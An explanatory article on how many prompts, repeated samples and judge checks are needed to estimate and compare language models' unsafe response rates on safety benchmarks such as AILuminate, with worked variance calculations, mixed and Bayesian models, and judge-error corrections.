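# How many prompts and repeated samples it takes to rank language models on safety benchmarks

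## What a safety benchmark score is made of

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts, also called items, with a rule for deciding whether each answer is acceptable. Some benchmarks contain harmful requests, such as requests for help with something dangerous or illegal, that a language model should refuse. Others test for over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a few measure other properties, such as truthfulness. Developers use the results to decide on releases and advertise their models, and public leaderboards rank models by them.

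Evaluators usually publish a safety benchmark result as one number or grade per model. That number would differ slightly if they ran the same test again. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, opens with a team that ranks ten models, reruns the evaluation the next day and finds that the top two have swapped places, although the models haven't changed.

### From prompt to grade

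AILuminate, from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, is a typical harmful-request benchmark. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version. The official test set holds 12,000 English prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crimes, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. Contractors supplied the prompts. In some, the user asks outright, and in others the user offers a pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons keeps the set confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to it.

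The benchmark software sends each prompt to the model and records the response. A judge, which may be a person, a simple classifier or another language model, then labels the response safe or unsafe. AILuminate uses several language models that decide jointly, and people check a small share of the labels. A written standard defines what counts as unsafe. Under AILuminate's standard, a response may describe chemical weapons but may not enable or encourage anyone to make them. A response that gives medical or legal advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, even if the advice is inaccurate. Standards differ between benchmarks, so two benchmarks can label the same response differently.

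The unsafe rate is the share of responses that the judge labels unsafe. If the judge labels 600 of the 12,000 responses unsafe, the rate is 5%. When the prompts are attacks meant to break through a model's safeguards, researchers often call this figure the attack success rate. AILuminate converts the rate into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing it with the rate of a reference system. Other benchmarks publish a ranking of models by their rates.

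OR-Bench-Hard follows the same steps but reverses the scoring. Its prompts look harmful but are benign, a language model judges the responses, and a refusal counts against the model. A model that refused every request would look flawless on AILuminate and fail OR-Bench-Hard completely, so evaluators want both kinds of test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used 1,318 OR-Bench-Hard prompts in a study of eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. Models that did better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two harmful-request benchmarks, tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

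### Why the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent the same request for harmful instructions to one model 20 times. The model refused 3 times, gave a partial answer 9 times and complied fully 8 times.

Most of this variation comes from how language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. The new token joins the text and the process repeats. An early draw can shape the whole response, because a reply that opens with an apology will most likely go on to refuse.

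A setting called temperature controls how much the draw matters. The software divides every score z by the temperature T before it turns the scores into probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose only two openings are possible, a refusal with a score of 2 and a helpful answer with a score of 1. The refusal comes up in 73% of draws at T = 1 and in 97% at T = 0.3. At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Many evaluators choose it because they want reproducible results.

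A model that always picks the highest-scoring token can still give different responses to the same prompt. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order is affected by how many requests the server processes together in a batch, which varies with demand. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the other requests in the batch come from other users, so a person who sends the same prompt twice cannot hold these conditions fixed. The resulting differences are in the last digits of the token scores, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they are enough to reverse the order of two tokens nearly tied for first place. After that, the two responses can diverge.

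For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the team replaced the arithmetic routines with versions whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The repeatable versions were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

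Responses to the same prompt can differ in text and still get the same label. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts five times each through four small open models at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 7B produced five identical texts for only 17.6% of the prompts, but its label changed on only 9.2%. Across the four models, labels changed on about 5% to 12% of prompts. Some of those changes occurred because the judge occasionally gave identical texts different labels.

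The true unsafe probability is the chance that a model with particular settings gives an unsafe response to a particular prompt. It is the share of unsafe responses an evaluator would find after sending the prompt an unlimited number of times and labelling every response correctly. Nobody can observe it directly, because each sample (one generated response) gives only a yes or no. A prompt with a true unsafe probability of 40% has a 60% chance of looking safe if it is sampled only once. The model's unsafe rate on a benchmark estimates the average of these probabilities over the prompts.

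The probability depends on the settings as well as the model, since changing the temperature can change it. It also depends on the rule for labeling responses. Of Larsen's 20 responses, 40% are unsafe if only full compliance counts as unsafe, and 85% are if partial answers count too. Those responses covered four temperatures, so they do not estimate the probability at any one of them.

### How far to trust a single rate

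A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity that it estimates, over many imagined repetitions of the same study. For an average, evaluators commonly use the formula that appears in NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency: the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of their number. When each result is a yes or a no, the standard deviation depends only on the rate p, and the formula becomes

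standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of prompts, with one response to each.

If a model gives unsafe responses to 25 of 500 independent prompts, its unsafe response rate is 5%. The standard deviation for a single response, scored as safe or unsafe, is √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.218. Dividing this by √500, about 22.4, gives the rate a standard error of 0.0097, or roughly 1 percentage point.

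A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies. Here the interval runs from 3.1% to 6.9%. A second model that scored 6% on 500 prompts would have an interval from 3.9% to 8.1%, and we couldn't safely conclude from these scores that the first model is better. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. At the same 5% rate, AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would give a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and the 1,000 prompts of one hazard category would give 0.7.

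That calculation assumes the prompts are independent. AILuminate's suppliers could write some prompts as variants of a common seed, and a model may well treat such variants alike. If the 500 prompts were 100 seeds with five variants each, and all five variants of a seed always received the same label, the evaluation would have 100 independent observations and a standard error of 2.2 points.

Testing whether two models really differ involves three more terms. The false positive rate is how often the test finds a difference between models that do not differ; researchers usually set it at 5%. (Judges also make false positives when they mark a safe response unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues call those errors "false-unsafe", which avoids the confusion.) Power is the probability that the test detects a true difference of a stated size, and 80% is a common target. The minimum detectable effect is the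 smallest true difference that the test will detect with the chosen power. If it is 4 points and the true gap between two models is 2, the test will probably miss the gap, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the models are equally safe. A smaller standard error lowers the minimum detectable effect, and a stricter false positive rate raises it unless the evaluator collects more data.

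### Three sources of noise

Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in a safety score: the choice of prompts, chance in the model's responses, and error by the judge. A single unsafe rate combines all three, but an evaluator has to separate them because each needs a different remedy.

Two hypothetical models can have the same true average failure rate of 5% on a 500-prompt benchmark but fail in different ways. The first gives an unsafe answer to the same 25 prompts every time and never fails on the other 475. The second has a 5% chance of giving an unsafe answer to any prompt. If the evaluator reruns the same prompts, the first model fails exactly 25 times again, while the second could easily fail anywhere from 15 to 35 times. If the evaluator draws 500 new prompts, the first model's score also varies, because the new set may contain more or fewer of the prompts it fails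 on. A standard error of 1 point is therefore right for both models as a measure of how they would do on prompts of this kind in general, but it is far too large for the first model's score on these exact prompts, which never changes. Telling the two models apart requires more than one response per prompt.

Real tests show the same contrast. NIST researchers compared two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. On the task that asks questions about simple tables, the models answered a given question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. On the task that asks whether an argument is logically valid, the pattern was reversed. More samples per question therefore help mainly on the logic task, and more questions help mainly on the table task.

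If the judge tends to err in one direction, such as calling safe responses unsafe, the score shifts by an amount that extra prompts or samples won't remove. Ghosh and colleagues thought judge error was the largest source of error they had seen in AILuminate.

Stanford AIMS Lab also counts the wording of the prompt template as a component of the score, since a different format for the same question can reorder models even at temperature 0. An evaluator can prevent template differences from affecting a comparison by using one template throughout, but the ranking then holds only for that template.

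Psychometrics is the science of measuring abilities, knowledge and other mental traits from people's answers to test questions. The same problem arose first in human testing, because exams also use a limited selection of questions, people's answers vary from day to day, and exams often rely on markers who disagree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues apply psychometric methods directly to language models, treating the models as test-takers, prompts as questions and safe responses as correct answers.

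## Deciding what the score should estimate and measuring its noise in a pilot

Before choosing how many prompts and samples to use, an evaluator has to decide what the score should estimate. The score can describe only the benchmark's own prompts or all prompts of that kind, and it can be used to rank models against each other or to test one model against a limit. The evaluator also has to decide how to score a prompt that gets both safe and unsafe responses. The evaluator then runs a pilot, a small trial with several responses per prompt, to measure how much the score varies by chance.

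### The benchmark's own prompts or all prompts like them

A model's fixed-benchmark score is its true average on the prompts in the benchmark. Its generalised score is its true average over all the prompts the benchmark represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

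A developer who reruns the same 500 prompts after every change to a model, to see whether the change made it less safe, needs only the fixed-benchmark score. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs the generalised score, because its patients will type prompts that aren't in the benchmark. In its analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in fixed-benchmark score but not in generalised score. This happens when the models differ on those questions, but the set is too small to show that they differ on such questions in general.

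A generalised score estimates how a model would perform on a population of prompts beyond those tested. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". Safety prompts are rarely drawn at random, because contractors or researchers write them to a brief. The standard error of a generalised score therefore covers the other prompts that the same writers might have produced from that brief, but not the difference between those prompts and what real users or attackers send.

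The evaluator also has to decide whether the population includes other wordings of the same request. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, treat a benchmark as a random draw of questions, followed by a random draw of one wording for each. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks and compared each score on the original wording with the average over many rewordings. The two differed systematically in 38 of the 56 comparisons, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. For the score to cover other wordings, the evaluator has to include several wordings of each request in the pilot and treat them as one cluster rather than as separate prompts.

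### An average, a label for each prompt, or any failure at all

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 prompts to a model 10 times each. Eighty prompts never get an unsafe response, 10 prompts get 2 unsafe responses out of 10, and the other 10 prompts get 8 out of 10.

The average unsafe rate is 10%, because 100 of the 1,000 responses are unsafe. If the evaluator instead labels each prompt by majority vote, 10 of the 100 prompts are unsafe, which is also 10%, but only by coincidence. If a prompt counts as a failure when any of its responses is unsafe, the score is 20%.

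These scores take different numbers of samples to estimate. One sample per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average rate. Labeling each prompt takes more, because a prompt with a true unsafe probability of 20% gets the wrong label from one sample 20% of the time and from a majority of five samples about 6% of the time. Counting any failure takes the most samples, and the result depends on how many tries the evaluator allows. If one of the 80 apparently safe prompts has a true unsafe probability of 1%, ten samples will miss it about 90% of the time, but an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe response. An evaluator worried about persistent attackers should use this score and report the number of tries.

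The rule for labelling a response also needs to be final before the pilot, because a different rule changes the variances as well as the rate. This is harder for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, score the final answer separately from the reasoning, which can contain harmful help even when the answer is a refusal. They also report how often the model gives a final answer, so that a missing answer isn't mistaken for a refusal.

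### A ranking or a pass mark

A ranking depends only on differences between models. Prompts that are hard for every model raise every model's unsafe rate, and this effect largely cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from another. The relevant variance is therefore that of the difference between two models across prompts, and an evaluator can measure it only by running all the models on the same pilot prompts.

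A pass mark applies to one model's rate, so errors don't cancel as they can when comparing models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a capability threshold at 25% correct. A score of 24.9% is hardly more reassuring than one of 25.1%, so the evaluator needs both the estimate and the probability that the true rate is above the threshold.

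Weighting also matters more for a pass mark. Luettgau and colleagues tested one model on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated its accuracy at 47% and 84%, respectively. The overall score is about 78% if every question counts equally and about 66% if the two subjects count equally. Both averages are correct, but they measure different things. A safety benchmark with unequal numbers of prompts per hazard category has the same problem, and a model could pass with one weighting and fail with the other.

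### Two levels of chance

The usual statistical model of a benchmark has two levels. At the upper level, each prompt has its own true probability p of getting an unsafe response. The variance of p across prompts is the between-prompt variance, ω². At the lower level, each response to a prompt is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up unsafe with probability p. The variance of one toss is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and zero when the prompt always gets the same label. The average of p(1 − p) over all prompts is the sampling variance, σ².

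With one response per prompt, ω² and σ² add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate, so the simple formula √(p(1 − p)/n) needs no separate terms for prompts and responses. The two hypothetical models with 5% failure rates in the previous section both have a total variance of 0.0475. That variance is all ω² for the model that always fails on the same 25 prompts, and all σ² for the model with a 5% chance of failing on each prompt.

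Taking K samples per prompt and averaging them divides the variance of the coin tosses by K but doesn't change how much the prompts themselves differ. The average for a randomly chosen prompt therefore has a variance of ω² + σ²/K. Averaging over n independent prompts divides this by n:

standard error of the generalised score = √((ω² + σ²/K)/n)

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, prove this formula for repeated generations. For the fixed-benchmark score, the prompts would be the same in every repetition of the study, so the differences between them add no uncertainty and ω² drops out:

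standard error of the fixed-benchmark score = √(σ²/(nK))

The second formula holds only if the evaluator runs every prompt in the benchmark. A pilot that runs 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts covers only a sample of them, so its error in estimating the full benchmark score is nearly as large as the generalised error.

Taking more samples per prompt can make the fixed-benchmark error as small as the evaluator likes, but the generalised error never falls below √(ω²/n). Miller advises against adding more samples once σ²/K is much smaller than ω². In his example, the prompts' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes σ² twice as large as ω². Compared with one sample per prompt, two samples then cut the variance of the generalised score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds.

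Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the share of variance that comes from sampling can differ between models and benchmarks. They collected 50 responses per prompt at temperature 0.7 from four open models on tests of reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. For Ministral 8B on MuSR, a reasoning test, the standard error was 1.82 points with a single greedy response per prompt and 0.91 with 50 sampled ones, so about three-quarters of the variance came from sampling. For Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the same change only reduced the standard error from 0.44 to 0.40 points. None of these were safety tests, but the results show that an evaluator has to measure this share for their own model and benchmark because it can't be assumed from another.

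The generalised formula treats the prompts as independent draws, so its standard error comes out too small when related prompts get similar results. The fixed-benchmark formula needs only the responses to be independent of each other. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error of a generalised score was 0.44 points if he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 if he allowed for questions that share a passage. He recommends that a pilot on part of a benchmark include whole groups of related questions, because a pilot with one question from each group can't measure how alike the questions within a group are.

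### Estimating both variances from repeated samples

The estimate takes four steps.

1. For each prompt, divide the number of unsafe responses by K to get the prompt's observed rate r.
2. For each prompt, calculate r(1 − r) × K/(K − 1). The average over the prompts estimates σ².
3. Calculate the variance of the observed rates across prompts, dividing by n − 1. This is the raw spread.
4. Subtract σ²/K from the raw spread. The result estimates ω².

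The factor K/(K − 1) in the second step corrects for responses always lying closer to their own average than to the true probability. The subtraction in the fourth step is necessary because the observed rates vary more than the true probabilities. If 100 prompts all had a true unsafe probability of exactly 10%, ω² would be zero. With 10 samples each, some prompts would still show 0 unsafe responses, many would show 1 and a few would show 3 or 4. The raw spread would be about 0.009, all of it from chance in the samples. If the subtraction gives a negative number, which can happen when the prompts hardly differ, evaluators usually set ω² to zero.

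Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same subtraction when it estimates how much ability varies across models. Miller uses the raw spread without subtracting anything, and so do Zhang and colleagues. Miller asks for a K much larger than 1, and Zhang and colleagues used 50, so the overstatement was small in both cases, but it would be large in a pilot with only 2 or 3 samples per prompt.

A pilot with one sample per prompt can't separate the two variances, since the second step would divide by zero. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording questions changes models' scores, ran each version of a question only once, so it could only report an upper limit on the variance caused by the wording.

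An evaluator who plans to keep the pilot's K needs only the raw spread, because dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the generalised standard error. An evaluator needs to split the spread into between-prompt and within-prompt variance to predict the effect of a different K, calculate the standard error of the fixed-benchmark score, or use the sample-size formulas.

The σ² from a pilot includes any inconsistency in the judge's labels. The judge can also make errors that repeated samples won't reveal. In one set of AILuminate safety ratings, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) traced 43.8% of the variance to differences between judge models.

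### The pilot worked through

In the pilot of 100 prompts, the 80 prompts that never produced an unsafe response contribute nothing to σ². Each of the other 20 contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 10/9, or about 0.178. The average over all 100 prompts is 0.036.

The overall rate is 10%. The 80 safe prompts and the 10 prompts at 20% are each 10 points from it, and the 10 prompts at 80% are each 70 points away. The squared distances add up to 5.8, and dividing by 99 gives a raw spread of 0.0586. Subtracting 0.0036 leaves an ω² of 0.055.

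These two values give the standard error for any number of samples per prompt:

| Samples per prompt (K) | Generalised score, standard error in points | Fixed-benchmark score, standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 0 |

Collecting ten times as many responses cut the generalised standard error by only a fifth, from 3.0 to 2.4 points, but cut the fixed-benchmark standard error by more than two-thirds, from 1.9 to 0.6 points.

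Suppose the limit for release is an unsafe rate of 12%. With 10 samples per prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the fixed-benchmark score runs from 8.8% to 11.2%, so the model passes on these 100 prompts. The interval for the generalised score runs from 5.3% to 14.7%, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the model would pass on prompts of this kind in general. Unless the release rules specify which score the limit applies to, people could reasonably disagree about whether this model meets it.

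A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 responses as independent observations. That gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.95 points, which is too small for the generalised score and too large for the fixed-benchmark score.

Another option is to set the temperature to 0, which removes σ². Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. If each response in the pilot depended on a single token, a model at temperature 0 would always give the more likely response. The 10 prompts at 20% would always get safe responses, and the 10 prompts at 80% would always get unsafe ones. The average would still be 10%, but all the variance would be between prompts, and the generalised standard error would be 3.0 points however many samples the evaluator took. In another of Miller's examples, the change of temperature also moves the average, from 67%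 to 75%.

The pilot can also reveal faults in the test. Each of the 10 passes through the prompts gives an overall rate, and these rates should have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, the fixed-benchmark standard error for K = 1. A much wider spread means that something besides chance in the responses changed between passes. This seems to have happened in Zhang and colleagues' data. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the best and worst single-response runs of Qwen 2.5 7B differed by 2.3 points, about what the formula predicts for the extremes of 50 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 18.6 points, while the formula predicts about 3. Zhang and colleagues present the larger gap as the instability of single responses, but independent samples could hardly produce it, so a fault in some of the runs is more likely.

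Repeated samples can also expose bad prompts. Zhang and colleagues looked for GSM8K questions that Llama 3.1 70B almost always got wrong while giving consistent answers. They found 18 and checked them by hand, and 8 were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. In a safety pilot, prompts that always get an unsafe label for nearly identical responses are worth checking by hand too.

The estimates of ω² and σ² are uncertain. Most of the ω² comes from the 10 prompts with an 80% rate, and another draw of 100 prompts could easily contain 7 or 13 such prompts. With 7, ω² would be about 0.040, and with 13 it would be about 0.068. An evaluator planning a large study should also run the calculation with the higher value, since a study planned with too low a variance will miss differences it should detect.

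### Splitting the variance with a logistic mixed model

The four steps above suit a pilot with one model and the same number of samples for every prompt. Many pilots have several models, missing responses or grouped prompts. A logistic mixed model can handle all of these in one fit.

It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of an unsafe response divided by the chance of a safe one. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so effects can simply add up. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 10% has log-odds of −2.2. The basic equation is

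log-odds of an unsafe response = effect of the language model + effect of the prompt

The software estimates a separate number for each language model. It treats the prompts' effects as random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates their spread. NIST uses the broader name generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). Later sections rank language models with item response models, which start from the same equation.

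The spread of the prompt effects is on the log-odds scale, so an evaluator can't use it as ω² in the standard error formulas. Suppose a language model's effect is −2.2 and the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 2. A typical prompt then has a 10% probability of an unsafe response, but the average over all prompts is about 20%, because difficult prompts raise the average more than easy ones lower it. To get back to ordinary rates, the evaluator draws many prompt effects from the fitted distribution and converts each to a probability. The mean of these probabilities is the generalised score, and their variance is ω².

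Keller and colleagues at NIST tried this approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier models, using GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks. The approach gave generalised scores similar to simple averages, with more precise estimates of their uncertainty. On GPQA-Diamond, the confidence intervals were widest with the simple formula with n, narrower when repeated trials were averaged for each question, and narrowest with the mixed model. For the fixed-benchmark score, the simple formula gave intervals that were much too wide, because it counts the differences between questions as uncertainty.

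The fit also gives a difficulty for each question. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions proved. For safety prompts too, writers' labels such as "mild" or "severe" may well be a weak guide to which prompts will separate models.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The basic equation assumes that prompt effects are independent and normally distributed, and that a difficult prompt is harder by the same amount for every model. The last assumption often fails because a model may have a lasting weakness on a particular prompt. An evaluator can add a term for this prompt-by-model interaction, but only if the pilot has repeated samples. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that nobody can tell a lasting weakness from a chance failure with a single response. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks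 and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) collected 40 responses for each model-prompt pair, partly for this reason.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that a mixed model with a random effect for each question reproduces Miller's formulas for comparing two models and extends them to any number of models. But a mixed model can give wrong results if its terms are chosen badly. The paper's first attempt, a comparison of six models on MMLU-Pro, went wrong because of how it specified the random effects. NIST notes that mixed models offer at least some ways to check their assumptions. For a pilot with one model and equal numbers of samples per prompt, the four-step method needs fewer assumptions and is easier to check, so there is little reason to use a more elaborate one.

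### Bayesian versions for small pilots

Some evaluations are too expensive to run on 100 prompts. A single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars, which is partly why Luettgau and colleagues developed HiBayES, a free software package. They argue that methods relying on normal distributions need at least 20 to 30 observations per group, and they designed HiBayES to work with fewer.

HiBayES fits mixed models by Bayesian methods. The evaluator first chooses a prior, a distribution describing which values of each unknown are plausible before the test. The software combines the prior with the data to get a posterior, which describes which values are plausible afterwards. It draws thousands of random values from the posterior in four separate chains, and the evaluator checks that the chains agree before using the results. To judge whether a model meets a pass mark, the evaluator can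 use the share of draws above the safety limit, which estimates the probability that the model's true rate exceeds it.

The main benefit for small samples is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, and moves it further when the group has less data. Suppose 3 of 10 prompts in one hazard category get an unsafe response, while the average over all categories is 5%. If the true rates of categories typically vary by about 4 percentage points, a simple version of the calculation gives an estimate of about 11% for this category, since three failures in 10 prompts could be bad luck. With 30 failures in 100 prompts, the estimate would be about 24%.

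The amount of pooling depends on how much the groups really differ, and a small pilot provides little evidence of that, so the prior can determine the result. Luettgau and colleagues compared coding and reasoning using a prior under which the two subjects differ very little, but they had thousands of questions, which easily outweighed it. Near an unsafe rate of 5%, the same prior implies that hazard categories differ by about half a percentage point. With 10 prompts per category, it would pull the estimates for nearly all the categories to the same rate and could hide a category where the model is dangerous. An evaluator with a small pilot should therefore also fit the statistical model with a looser prior and see whether the conclusion changes.

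Luettgau and colleagues also suggest concluding that two models perform equally well when one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky with small samples. A model tested on 10 prompts might have an interval from 1% to 35%, which would contain a thoroughly tested model's interval of 4% to 6%, although the first model could be several times less safe. It is better to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller than that.

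Small pilots often contain many prompts that always get the same label. Luettgau and colleagues saw this on GAIA, a set of 165 practical tasks for AI agents, where four models mostly either succeeded or failed on all 10 attempts at a task. They compared two versions of their statistical model. The standard version gave each task a single success probability, fixed by the task's difficulty and the AI model attempting it. The beta-binomial version let each probability vary around that value, including close to 0 or 1, and predicted the data better. A safety pilot in which 80 of 100 prompts never get an unsafe response has a similar pattern, so an evaluator should try the beta-binomial version before trusting the variances from the standard one.

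## Checking how much error the judge adds

Adding prompts or samples doesn't remove an error that the judge makes consistently. A judge that mistakes violent fiction for encouragement of violence will make that mistake in every sample and on every new prompt of the same kind. An evaluator has to compare some of the judge's labels with careful human labels to find and correct the error.

### How a consistent error changes the unsafe rate

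Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge labels unsafe. Specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. The responses a judge flags include the unsafe ones it catches and the safe ones it flags by mistake, so

observed unsafe rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this classical formula for an imperfect test to language models that act as judges. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. The judge correctly flags 1.9% of all responses as unsafe and wrongly flags almost 2% more. The observed unsafe rate is about 3.9%, and about half of the flagged responses are safe.

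*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates of unsafe responses and understates high ones. With this judge, the switch happens at a true rate of 29%, so a model with a lower rate than that will look less safe than it is.

If the judge has the same error rates on every model, it keeps the models in the right order but shrinks the gaps between them. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. The judge in the example has a J of 0.93, so a second model with a true rate of 5% would score 6.7%, and the true gap of 3 points would be measured as 2.8.

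Judges can do much worse on responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its group of judge models passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, which gives a J of 0.46. If these rates held for every model, a perfectly safe model would have 38% of its responses flagged, and a true gap of 10 points between two models would be measured as less than 5. MLCommons grades each model against a fixed reference system to offset some of this error, but warns that the error may not cancel evenly in every comparison.

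An error that differs between models is more dangerous because it can create a gap where none exists. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 2%, but the second often repeats the harmful request before refusing it. This lowers the judge's specificity on the second model's responses to 95%. The first model scores 3.9% and the second 6.8%. With enough prompts, this false gap of 2.9 points will become statistically significant.

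### How accurate judges are on safety responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well four published judges recognise successful attacks. The researchers used five attack methods with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench on four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B. People labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a response counted as harmful if it scored 3 or higher. The researchers then compared the judges with these labels on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful.

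Judges often did little better than guessing. On direct requests to Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench's own judge was right only 45% of the time. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. For JailJudge, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold for calling a response harmful would not have helped much.

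The researchers only labelled responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so these figures are not error rates for a whole benchmark. The test left out the plain refusals that judges easily get right. The paper reports that 78% of the labelled responses were harmful, but its counts (1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless) give 22%. By those counts, almost four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false. The study can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

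In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) got much better results from the same HarmBench judge, which agreed with human labels on 88.3% of 400 responses, some of them refusals. The best of six judges, JADES, was right on 92.3% of these and on 95.2% of a second set of 330 responses without refusals. Accuracy can still be misleading when harmful responses are rare. On the second set, where 73 responses were harmful, the JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but over a third of the responses it flagged as harmful were not. The studies differ in their models, attacks and selection of responses, so evaluators have to measure a judge's error rates on the responses they are evaluating instead of taking them from a published test.

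False flags inflate an attack's measured success rate most when the attacker gets many tries. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any response. If a judge has a specificity of 98% and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful response has an 87% chance of at least one false flag in 100 tries. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards.

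To make this correction, they multiplied the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) points out that this removes false flags but doesn't restore harmful responses that the judge missed. The study found that a dedicated classifier flagged too many responses, while general language models used as judges missed too many harmful ones. Some of these models reacted to a sentence of refusal and ignored harmful content after it, a mistake that a careful human labeller also made twice.

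### Separating the judge from the model and the prompts

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, divides the variance of a score among its sources and predicts how the total error would change with a different design. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies it to a design in which every judge scores every system (a language model with a particular set of instructions) on every prompt several times.

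A judge that is strict with every system doesn't affect a comparison, and neither does a prompt that is hard for every system. Four sources of error remain:

| Component | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| System by prompt | A system does better or worse on a particular prompt than its average predicts | More prompts |
| System by judge | A judge favours or penalises a particular system | More judges |
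| System by prompt by judge | A judge favours or penalises a system on a particular prompt | More prompts or more judges |
| Repeat | The judge scores the same response differently on another try | More prompts, judges or repeats |

Writing V for the variance of each component, n for the number of prompts, m for the number of judges and R for the number of repeats, the error variance of one system's score is

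V(system × prompt)/n + V(system × judge)/m + V(system × prompt × judge)/(n × m) + V(repeat)/(n × m × R)

The repeats in this formula are repeated judgements of the same response. If each system gives only one response per prompt, random variation in its responses counts towards the system-by-prompt component.

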